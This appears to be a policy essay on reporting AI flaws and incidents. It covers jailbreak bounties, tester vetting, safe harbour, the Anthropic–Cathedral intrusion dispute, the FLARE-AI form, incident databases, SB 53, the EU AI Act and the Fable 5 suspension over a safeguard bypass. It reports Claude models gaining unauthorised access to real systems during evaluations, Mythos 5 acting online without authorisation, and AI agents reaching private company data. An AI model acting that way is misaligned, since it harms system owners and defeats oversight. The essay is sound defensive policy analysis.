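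More people can report jailbreaks that help with hacking. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 after suspending it, it opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers could submit them. Quartz (2026) notes that Anthropic was also working on its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One reason to accept reports from more people here may be that security already has many independent researchers and established ways of disclosing flaws.

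### What vetting testers leaves unprotected

Some tests need a model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, are meant to block hacking, red-teaming and work on bug bounties until Anthropic can better limit these uses to people it trusts. This protects the public from attackers, but it keeps ordinary security researchers from using the model to find flaws they could report.

Anthropic vets security professionals before giving them access to its models with fewer safeguards. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) describes the programme's expansion in October. Partners in an earlier programme, Project Glasswing, had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. According to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, the expanded programme has three tiers. Tiers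 are better than a single list of trusted people, because a newcomer can start with limited access and the developer doesn't have to give everyone its strongest model.

Those figures show that selected teams can find many flaws, but not whether a more open group would have found more. They also concern flaws in other companies' software. Teams good at finding software flaws may not be the best at noticing when Claude itself gives dangerous advice.

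Outsiders can also gain access through systems set up for approved users. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had used a supplier's computer system to reach its restricted Mythos model within days of the model's limited release in April. Checking the testers' backgrounds would not have prevented that, so the developer also has to check every company through which testers get access.

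A model can do damage during a test even if the testers are careful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup gave the models internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A developer would readily approve the evaluators in both cases, so for models like these, an isolated test environment is at least as important as a trustworthy tester.

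### Safe harbour and the case for broader access

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that flaw reporting is far less developed for general-purpose AI than for software. They want standard report forms and rules for researchers, broad disclosure programmes, legal safe harbours, and a way to pass reports to everyone whose system may be affected. The last proposal matters because many jailbreaks that work on one company's model also work on others.

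A public jailbreak may endanger several companies' models at once, which is a reason for secrecy. But if a tester may tell only one company, the others stay vulnerable to a technique that an attacker could discover independently. Anthropic promises in its bounty rules never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. OpenAI's biology agreement covers all findings, so its testers would probably need permission to do this. A sensible compromise would let testers tell other developers' safety teams while keeping the technique from the public.

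Anthropic offers safe harbour for research that follows its rules in good faith, but it decides who qualifies in its "sole determination". The safe harbour protects researchers from legal action but not from account suspension. It may not cover jailbreaks either, because the policy places them out of scope.

The developer has some reason to keep its discretion over whom to protect. Otherwise a thief could copy customers' data, call it research and claim protection. But researchers can't rely much on a promise of protection if the developer they have embarrassed decides afterwards whether it applies. The developer could list actions that are always protected, such as testing on one's own account and sending the results only to the developer, and keep its discretion for unusual cases.

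Jailbreak researchers probably face a more immediate risk of losing their accounts than of being sued. Anthropic says it could monitor and investigate users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, which honest testers and attackers both do. The public bounty already has a way to tell them apart, because researchers must register any new accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to the requests they send. Anthropic could accept jailbreak testing from registered accounts too, promise not to suspend them for it, and watch them more closely. A criminal could also register, but would gain no better access to the model and would attract attention.

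Developers also have good reason to delay publication until they have fixed a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) nevertheless cuts the period before the company discloses vulnerabilities from 90 days to 30 for the most serious ones and 45 for the rest. Researchers who find flaws in Anthropic's own systems must wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else. The bounty's rules set no deadline for that confirmation, though they refer researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

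A deadline is harder to apply to a jailbreak, because the company may not have a fix after 30 days and the prompt would still work. But the developer could announce after 45 days that someone had found a universal jailbreak, how severe it was and whether it still worked, while keeping the prompt secret for longer. Customers would then know the safeguards had failed, and attackers would learn very little. The tester could also show that they had found something, which matters to people who depend on published work for a job.

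### Where permission ends: Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security start-up Cathedral disagreed about what a bug bounty permits. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses.

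Most of the detail comes from the Washington Post, which saw a draft of Cathedral's report. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), says Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug bounty. The data it reached included meeting records, salaries, job offers and internal chats about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers accessed limited parts of its systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

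Cathedral presented the intrusion as evidence that ordinary office software can endanger the most advanced companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk to national security, broken some of the bounty's rules and not fully disclosed what it did. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which makes the 12 hours less impressive. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good research practice.

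The May version of the bounty's rules requires researchers to go no further than they must to prove that a vulnerability exists, and forbids reading messages or other data unless the access is inadvertent. A tester can usually prove access to a chat system without opening the chats, so Anthropic seems to have the better argument if Cathedral's agents opened them deliberately. "Inadvertent" is harder to define when an AI agent does the work. The agent may open a hundred files before anybody looks at its log, but the firm decided what it was allowed to open.

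Anthropic can promise not to sue over tests of its own systems, but it can't make that promise for the suppliers of its outside software. The rules do not fully explain what a researcher should do when a supplier's product leads into Anthropic's network. Under them, Anthropic may choose to pay $100 for vulnerabilities that third parties fix with its coordination, which suggests that it expects some reports of this kind. A researcher could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants to hear about such flaws and still have no permission from the supplier to test its product.

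The rules also require written confirmation before a researcher tells a third party about a vulnerability. It is unclear whether Cathedral had that confirmation before the Post saw its draft. The rules allow testing only to find vulnerabilities and report them to Anthropic, but publicity may have been part of Cathedral's plan. Cathedral sells security tools, and people familiar with the work told the Post that Cathedral wanted to highlight the risks facing AI companies.

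None of this invalidates the finding. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report at the Post's request, said the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought the problem was common and difficult, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it. The company closed the access the same day and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. It was right to do this first, because a vulnerability needs to be closed even if the tester who found it behaved badly.

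An operator can prevent much of this kind of argument by deciding in advance what counts as proof. It could place a decoy file in each important system and pay researchers who retrieve it, so that nobody needs to open a salary record. Its rules could list the suppliers that have agreed to testing. When researchers use AI agents, the rules could require a person to approve each step after the first successful entry, and require the report to include a complete log. Under such rules, Cathedral could have proved its claim without reading anything private, and Anthropic could have checked what the agents had done.

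### Matching access to the danger

The table weighs the danger of a finding against the need for varied testers. That need is greatest when nobody can predict who will notice a problem or which approach will work. It is smaller when a test requires specialist knowledge, for example to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct. Developers can also influence the testers they select, which is another reason for developers not to rely only on the vetted groups in the last two rows for findings.

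| Danger of the finding | Need for varied testers | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|
| Low: offensive answers or information that is easy to find | High | Open form, with freedom to publish |
| Low: classifiers guarding a harmless subject | High | Open contest with automatic grading |
| Moderate: flaws in the developer's own business systems | High | Open bounty with safe harbour, decoy files and a list of permitted suppliers |
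| Moderate: jailbreaks of a released model that the developer can fix | High | Anyone who registers an account and accepts a time limit on secrecy |
| High: universal jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons | Moderate | Application open to newcomers, a confidential technique, and a simple route for people outside the programme who find one |
| Very high: an unreleased model or one without safeguards | Low | Small vetted group in an isolated environment |

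## Design the form and routing for flaw and incident reports

Even if a channel is open to everyone, people have to find it, work out whether it covers their problem and complete the form. Some give up at each stage, and operators rarely think of this dropout as a restriction.

*FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, compares 12 reporting systems belonging to developers, public databases and bodies that coordinate security fixes. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including both senders and recipients of reports. They identified five design problems.

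| Problem | What they found |
|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes |
| Scope is unclear | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme accepts only three |
| Forms collect different information | The total number of fields ranges from 7 to 53 |
| Reports stay where they arrive | Eight systems coordinate with other organisations, but there is little sign that developers share reports with competitors |
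| Illegal material gets little guidance | Only one system explains how to handle child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence |

### Restrictions built into the form

OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd is the shortest, with seven fields, four of them compulsory. The longest, from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. The form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has up to 20 compulsory fields. If 2% of people gave up at each compulsory field, about 92% would complete a form with four and 67% would complete a form with 20. The form with 20 would lose a third of the people who started it, roughly the share of good edits that the wikis in Hill and Shaw's study lost by requiring accounts.

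A shorter form can collect more information than a longer one. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content has 12 to 15 fields and covers eight kinds of information, while its Bugcrowd form has seven fields and covers 11. Operators can therefore shorten some forms without losing anything a reviewer needs.

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, although nine allow public disclosure. Requiring a name may deter an employee who fears losing a job, or someone whose evidence is an embarrassing conversation with a chatbot. Unclear scope discourages people with unusual findings and also brings in reports that the channel cannot use, so a clearer description of scope can help both reporters and reviewers.

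Completion rates exclude people who never found the form. An operator could ask 20 users to report a made-up flaw, starting from the product's home page, and watch where they get stuck.

### Few questions or enough detail

The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted short forms, but the people who receive reports wanted detail. To reproduce a problem with Claude, for example, Anthropic needs to know the model, its version and whether the person used the website, the API or another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for the other details. AI developers also wanted a way to identify the conversation in their logs. Recipients said it was important to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or soon would, but only two of the forms include this question.

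Asking for more detail is worthwhile if it saves more review time than the lost valid reports are worth. In the earlier example with 15 valid reports in 100, suppose a longer form cuts review from three hours to two per report but deters a fifth of senders, whether or not their reports are valid. The operator saves 140 hours of review and loses three valid reports worth 40 hours each, for a net gain of 20 hours. If valid reports were worth 400 hours each, the longer form would result in a net loss of 1,060 hours.

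Asking for details in stages avoids some of this loss. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), lets companies submit an initial report, a follow-up and a final one. A public form could accept a two-sentence account, and a reviewer could request more if the account looked plausible. But the reviewer would need some way to reach the sender.

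### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an open-source, eight-step form for reporting any kind of flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the case involves such material, the form stops the normal submission and directs the person to specialist authorities.

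The other two answers determine which questions appear next. For example, someone reporting that a robot injured a bystander does not have to describe an attacker's methods. Six fields are required, and people who know more can complete up to 30. The form accepts "unknown" because users often cannot tell which model a company's chatbot uses.

The software then produces a machine-readable report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that different databases can interpret it in the same way. The reporter can download the file without sending it, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. The software suggests these recipients based on the affected system and the type of flaw.

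A report can follow a standard format and still be unreliable. Longpre and colleagues print an example report in which a researcher extracts part of an OpenAI model's weights during a test. The report labels this as real-world harm of high severity, but the AI Incident Database would normally classify such a demonstration as an "issue", its term for a hazard. The example also has no field for whether anyone has checked the report. An operator should add one, or recipients may mistake the sender's opinion for a finding.

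The only evidence of the form's use comes from trial sessions in which security researchers entered flaws they had already found into early prototypes. The designers fixed confusing terms and other obstacles that came up. Because the participants were experts with real findings, the sessions cannot show whether ordinary users would finish the form or how much spam it would attract. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting rates and triage to future research.

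### One report, many recipients

Because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, sending one report to all of them can save a lot of time. But it also multiplies the time wasted on spam. If a sender selects 12 recipients and each spends three hours on the report, a worthless submission takes 36 hours instead of three. The researchers consulted for the study warned that reports with small variations in the prompt could flood the system. They suggested catching these with software that compares meaning, since a search for identical text would miss them.

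A coordinator could check each report once and forward only the valid ones. If 15% were valid, the average time spent on each report would fall from 36 hours to 8.4, which is three hours for the first check plus 15% of 36. But the coordinator's mistakes would then affect every company. If Bugcrowd had been checking reports for 12 companies when it closed PromptArmor's valid report, none of them would have seen it.

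It seems better to send the report immediately to the developer whose product the reporter tested, and to the other companies once somebody has confirmed it. An urgent report could go to everyone at once. FLARE-AI's design includes status updates for reporters and coordinators, which could help with this routing. Recipients should be more willing to rely on each other's confirmations than on each other's rejections, because a jailbreak that fails on one model may work on another.

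Limits on repeated false reports would have to apply when people send a report, since FLARE-AI lets them write and download one without identifying themselves.

### Open submission with editors

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but its editors decide what to publish. Its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident number 1697 in September 2026. The site lists only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed the field, it found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents from the public.

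Their guide has editors ask five questions before accepting an incident: was there a specific event, can they identify an AI system, did that system help cause the event, was there harm or near harm, and does at least one source support the essential facts? To judge causation, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. For example, a leak of employees' data from a company's AI project does not qualify if an ordinary password mistake caused it.

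Some doubt remains even after editors apply these tests. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable. The database deals with this partly by adding "reportedly" or "allegedly" to titles where the facts are in dispute, while an official finding can appear as a plain statement. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise, reclassify or remove the record.

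Open submission has not spread the work very widely. The AI Incident Database credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, more than half the total. Anonymous contributors come second with 156. A small editorial team can keep the records consistent, but then the collection depends heavily on what the team has time to look for.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, at least 15 of them about Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and had worked backwards through the local news. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that Kosovo had an exceptional problem with AI. The search preserved cases that the international press had mostly missed, but it doesn't show how often they happen in Kosovo compared with other countries.

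### When readers mistake reports for findings

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System has had a worse version of this problem. Government health agencies have run it since 1990 to collect reports of illness after vaccination. Anyone can submit a report, and the public data include illnesses that nobody has shown a vaccine caused. The doctor Jim Laidler tested the system by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted his report, and officials removed it only after contacting him.

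Truthful reports that mislead are a bigger difficulty than jokes and lies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, US vaccination providers had to report deaths after vaccination whatever the cause. Opponents of the vaccines then presented the number of reported deaths as the number of people the vaccines had killed. If doctors gave a harmless vaccine to a million elderly people with an average annual death rate of 5%, about 960 of them would still die in the following week.

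The unverified reports have still been valuable. In 1999, reports of bowel obstruction in infants led officials to suspend use of the first US rotavirus vaccine. Officials treated the reports as a reason to investigate, and later studies comparing vaccinated children with others confirmed the risk. An AI database can be useful in the same way if it makes clear which claims nobody has checked. It should mark those claims in each entry and in the downloadable data, since people who share a screenshot or a total seldom include a general warning from another page.

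AI incident counts are even harder to turn into rates. Health agencies know roughly how many doses people have received, but outsiders rarely know how many conversations a chatbot has had about medicines. If a popular chatbot receives ten reports and a little-used one receives two, the popular one is not necessarily more dangerous.

### Anonymous reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats anonymity as one of seven basic design choices for a reporting system. How much anonymity hinders the reviewer depends on the evidence. An anonymous person can send the AI Incident Database a link to a court ruling, and an editor can check the ruling without knowing who sent it. If the only evidence is the sender's own experience, the editor will probably have questions, and anonymity can make it harder to ask them.

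The operator can give each anonymous sender a case number and a password for a private message page. This lets the reviewer ask questions without learning a name or email address. The sender has to remember to return, though, so the form should ask for the most important evidence at the start.

Evidence can also identify the person who sent it. A conversation's session number helps a developer find the right log, but it may reveal the user's account. The form should explain this and let people withhold the number from the developer. FLARE-AI's designers made contact details optional after hearing that requiring them discouraged anonymous reports. However, their technical description still lists a reporter identifier as a required field, and they would need to resolve this conflict before promising anonymity.

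### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its incident-reporting duty covers every developer of such models, while some other duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, from the state's emergency services office, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report "critical safety incidents". According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat.

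The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A user who becomes ill after following a chatbot's medical advice can submit a report through the portal, but the report would probably fall outside its scope. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests. The exemption protects people who report but keeps the public from seeing how the office handled a particular case. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that the office will publish only an anonymized annual summary.

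Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for these systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Stand-alone systems on the market by the first date need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, except for those that public authorities use.

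The Article 73 duty has little to apply to in practice before December 2027, because *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the postponed provisions as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the rules that determine whether a system is high-risk. Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, so its own starting date may not have changed. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

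| | SB 53 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most advanced models | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Who receives reports | California's emergency services office | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 15 days, shorter for deaths and some other cases |
| Public route | The same portal | None in Article 73, but anyone can complain to an authority about a breach of the Act |
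| Practical start | 1 January 2026 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Larger developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU's whistleblower rules cover a wider group, including contractors and former employees, but they protect reports of legal breaches, so someone who reports dangerous behaviour that breaks no law may not qualify.

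Companies sometimes report more than the law requires. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. But McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a detailed record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. This gives companies a reason to avoid calling something an incident, even in internal records. Public forms are therefore still necessary even where the law requires companies to report.

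### A report from submission to publication

Suppose a woman asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot says yes, and she spends the following night in hospital. The AI Incident Database works from public sources, so she would first have to post her account publicly or find a journalist to write about it. The reporting channel in this example also accepts private accounts.

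She answers yes to the question about harm and no to the questions about attackers and child sexual abuse material. The form then asks what happened, when it happened, and which system she used. She enters the pharmacy's name and selects "unknown" for the model. She attaches a screenshot and her hospital discharge letter. She chooses to stay anonymous but receive messages through a private page.

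The reviewer asks the chatbot the same question ten times and gets the same dangerous answer four times. With the woman's permission, the reviewer also sends her session number to the pharmacy, which finds the conversation in its logs. The discharge letter confirms that she was in hospital but does not give the cause.

Over the next two weeks, 11 more submissions arrive. Six link to news articles about her case, and three repeat those articles in slightly different words. The other two describe another customer who fell ill after similar advice. The reviewer attaches the six articles to the original record, sets aside the three repetitions and opens a second record for the other customer. The channel has now received 12 submissions about two incidents. Software could suggest which submissions belong together, but a person should decide, because the second customer's account may look more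 like the first customer's than the news articles do.

Merging also saves time. A full three-hour check of each of the 12 submissions would take 36 hours. Checking the two incidents in full and spending ten minutes on each of the other ten submissions takes less than eight hours.

The reviewer publishes the first record under the title "Pharmacy Chatbot Reportedly Told Customer That Interacting Medicines Were Safe". The reviewer labels each claim separately, because a single label such as "verified" would suggest that the reviewer had confirmed the cause of the illness.

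| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gave the advice | Screenshot, company log and repeated test | Confirmed |
| The customer went to hospital | Discharge letter | Supported by a document |
| The medicines caused her illness | Her own account | Not verified |

The reviewer sends the report to the pharmacy and asks it to pass the details to the company that built the model. If a doctor later finds that the woman had food poisoning, the reviewer changes the third label to "contradicted" and tells every organisation that received a copy. The pharmacy still needs to fix the chatbot, because the evidence for its dangerous advice has not changed.

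## Judge reports and hear challenges to the judgment

The pharmacy in the last example might dispute the label "confirmed", and the customer might dispute a decision to dismiss her account. In June 2026 Anthropic's most capable public model went offline for almost three weeks because of an argument over one report of a safeguard failure. The company and the US government had no agreed way to settle the argument.

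### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards, including classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. A week earlier President Trump had issued an executive order on advanced AI. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026).

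Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). Amazon then told US officials on the night of 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

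On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

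The next day David Sacks, a Trump adviser, published the administration's account. More than 80 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and Anthropic's engineers went to Washington. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a classifier to block the reported technique. Fable returned on 1 July.

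### Two accounts of one report

| Question | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government agree to the release? | Anthropic failed to honour the executive order | The government explicitly approved Fable |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | It declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It never refused, and at first received no details |
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened Mythos's hacking abilities to the public | It allowed routine defensive work that other models also do |
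| Who checked the report? | The government ran its own tests | The government offered only verbal evidence at first |

The claim that the government approved the release comes from Anthropic and people close to it, whose accounts differ. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the company's claim of explicit approval, but two days earlier a source close to Anthropic had said only that the government did not object, which does not necessarily mean it approved.

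According to Sacks, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source close to the company denies this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two sides also disagree about whether the company had claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as refusing. Anthropic kept the model online when officials asked it to take it down. The officials probably saw that as a refusal, while the company may have thought it was still waiting to hear what it should fix.

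The most detailed outside assessment came from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports her view that Amazon's researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need every day. She accepted that an attacker could use the same help to spot weaknesses, but found that it did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, which is to find several weaknesses and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic had asked her for the review, so she was not a neutral judge, though the experts who signed the open letter reached a similar conclusion.

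Anthropic is the only source for several important facts. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, that eight other models could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, and that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) consider both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), however, a US official says that CAISI and the National Security Agency found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made it fix more. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but still let this technique through.

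Anthropic's description of the bypass also changed. On 12 June the company mentioned a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but still called the work routine and defensive. Anthropic says elsewhere that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so by its own rules this looks like a real safeguard failure, though it may have been harmless if older models write the same code.

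Much of the dispute therefore seems to have mixed up two questions. The government was alarmed that a safeguard had failed, and Anthropic answered that the failure gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what the technique could do on harder code. A judge would have wanted to test the technique on vulnerabilities that the weaker models could not find.

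Later evidence does not settle the question either. In July the safety organisation FAR.AI published a test of how much it costs to jailbreak four companies' models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but defeating those of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were better than most. But FAR.AI published the results after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so they are weaker evidence about the version that Amazon's researchers had beaten.

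### What the dispute lacked

Anthropic could not properly answer the case against it because it had not received that case in writing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company had to work from a report it believed was the basis of the order. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, shows that Lutnick did give a general reason, which was his fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A company can't rebut a fear like that without knowing what technique the services would use and what they would gain from it.

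The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a source quoted by Semafor. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, even a perfect answer to Amazon's report might not have restored access.

The two sides also had no shared scale of severity. Sacks thought any bypass giving access to a cyberweapon was serious by definition. Anthropic thought a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying Sacks's standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Either position would be easier to defend if a rule written before the dispute had set the level of danger that justifies a recall.

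The government gave Anthropic no formal hearing before acting, although there were several calls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to. He said the letter was of a kind that privately informs a company of a new licence requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters about sales of computer chips to China. It calls the breadth of this one unprecedented and notes that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis. Export-control experts told Reuters that the department may have lacked the authority to issue the order, because people use AI models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote use.

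Nobody neutral judged the report. Amazon sells AI models and has billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, so it had reasons both to hurt Anthropic and to help it. Anthropic was defending its own product. CAISI had the technical knowledge, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments. If the government did make its own assessment, publishing even a short summary would have strengthened its case.

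### When to act before a hearing

The government still had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if US researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Giving a company ten days to reply would make no sense if attackers could use those days to break into a power grid.

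Suppose p is the chance that the danger is real, L the harm per day if it is real and the model stays online, and C the cost per day of a suspension. Suspending the model during the hearing is better if:

pL > C

With a 5% chance that the danger is real, L must be more than 20 times C. The length of the hearing doesn't change this ratio, because both losses grow with each day it takes, but it does determine how much is lost to a false alarm. If the Fable suspension was a mistake, deciding after seven days instead of 19 would have avoided almost two-thirds of the loss.

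C includes more than Anthropic's lost revenue, because security teams also lost a tool they could have used to repair software. The open letter argued that this put them at a disadvantage against their adversaries. L may also have been small if attackers could get the same help from other models. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, but that comparison was about the whole model. The order rested on a particular bypass, and the dispute was over how much of Mythos's ability that bypass exposed.

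Acting before a report has been examined can be much easier to justify if the measure is narrow. Fable already passed blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. While the two sides examined the report, Anthropic could have sent all requests related to code security there too, without affecting people who wanted help with an essay. Officials might not have trusted the classifiers to recognise those requests, since a classifier had just failed. But they could have tested the measure in a day or two, and a ban on all foreign nationals was bound to affect far more people than the feared attackers.

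### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic drafted the severity scale described earlier because there was no common standard. It adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below, so a difference of two levels between two people's ratings is a large disagreement.

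An output scores higher on capability gain if it speeds up experts than if it helps only novices. The score falls if the technique produces many wrong answers that an expert has to sort through. A capability gain score of zero ends the process and makes the finding CJS-0, regardless of how many tasks the jailbreak works on.

Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and experience with language models somebody needs to turn a known technique into an attack. A jailbreak that is very useful to a skilled hacker could still score low on this measure if it needs careful prompting and many retries.

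The total sets a minimum level, which whoever makes the final decision may raise but not lower. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced a new, critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique itself is narrow, because the developer has no fix in the near term, or because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other open findings. This rule protects reporters from a manager who accepts the calculation but then wants to lower an inconvenient result. However, it also puts more pressure on the first scores, because a developer who wants a mild result can get one only through those scores.

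The zero for capability gain is the obvious score to challenge. Anthropic's account of the Fable bypass implies a zero, since Anthropic says other available models could do the same. Sacks's account implies a high score. The scale would have narrowed their argument to a question that somebody could test by giving several models the same tasks, though it would not have ended the argument. The draft does not specify whether the power to raise a level still applies after a zero has ended the scoring. That power should still apply, because the zero depends on which tools and tasks the scorer happened to compare.

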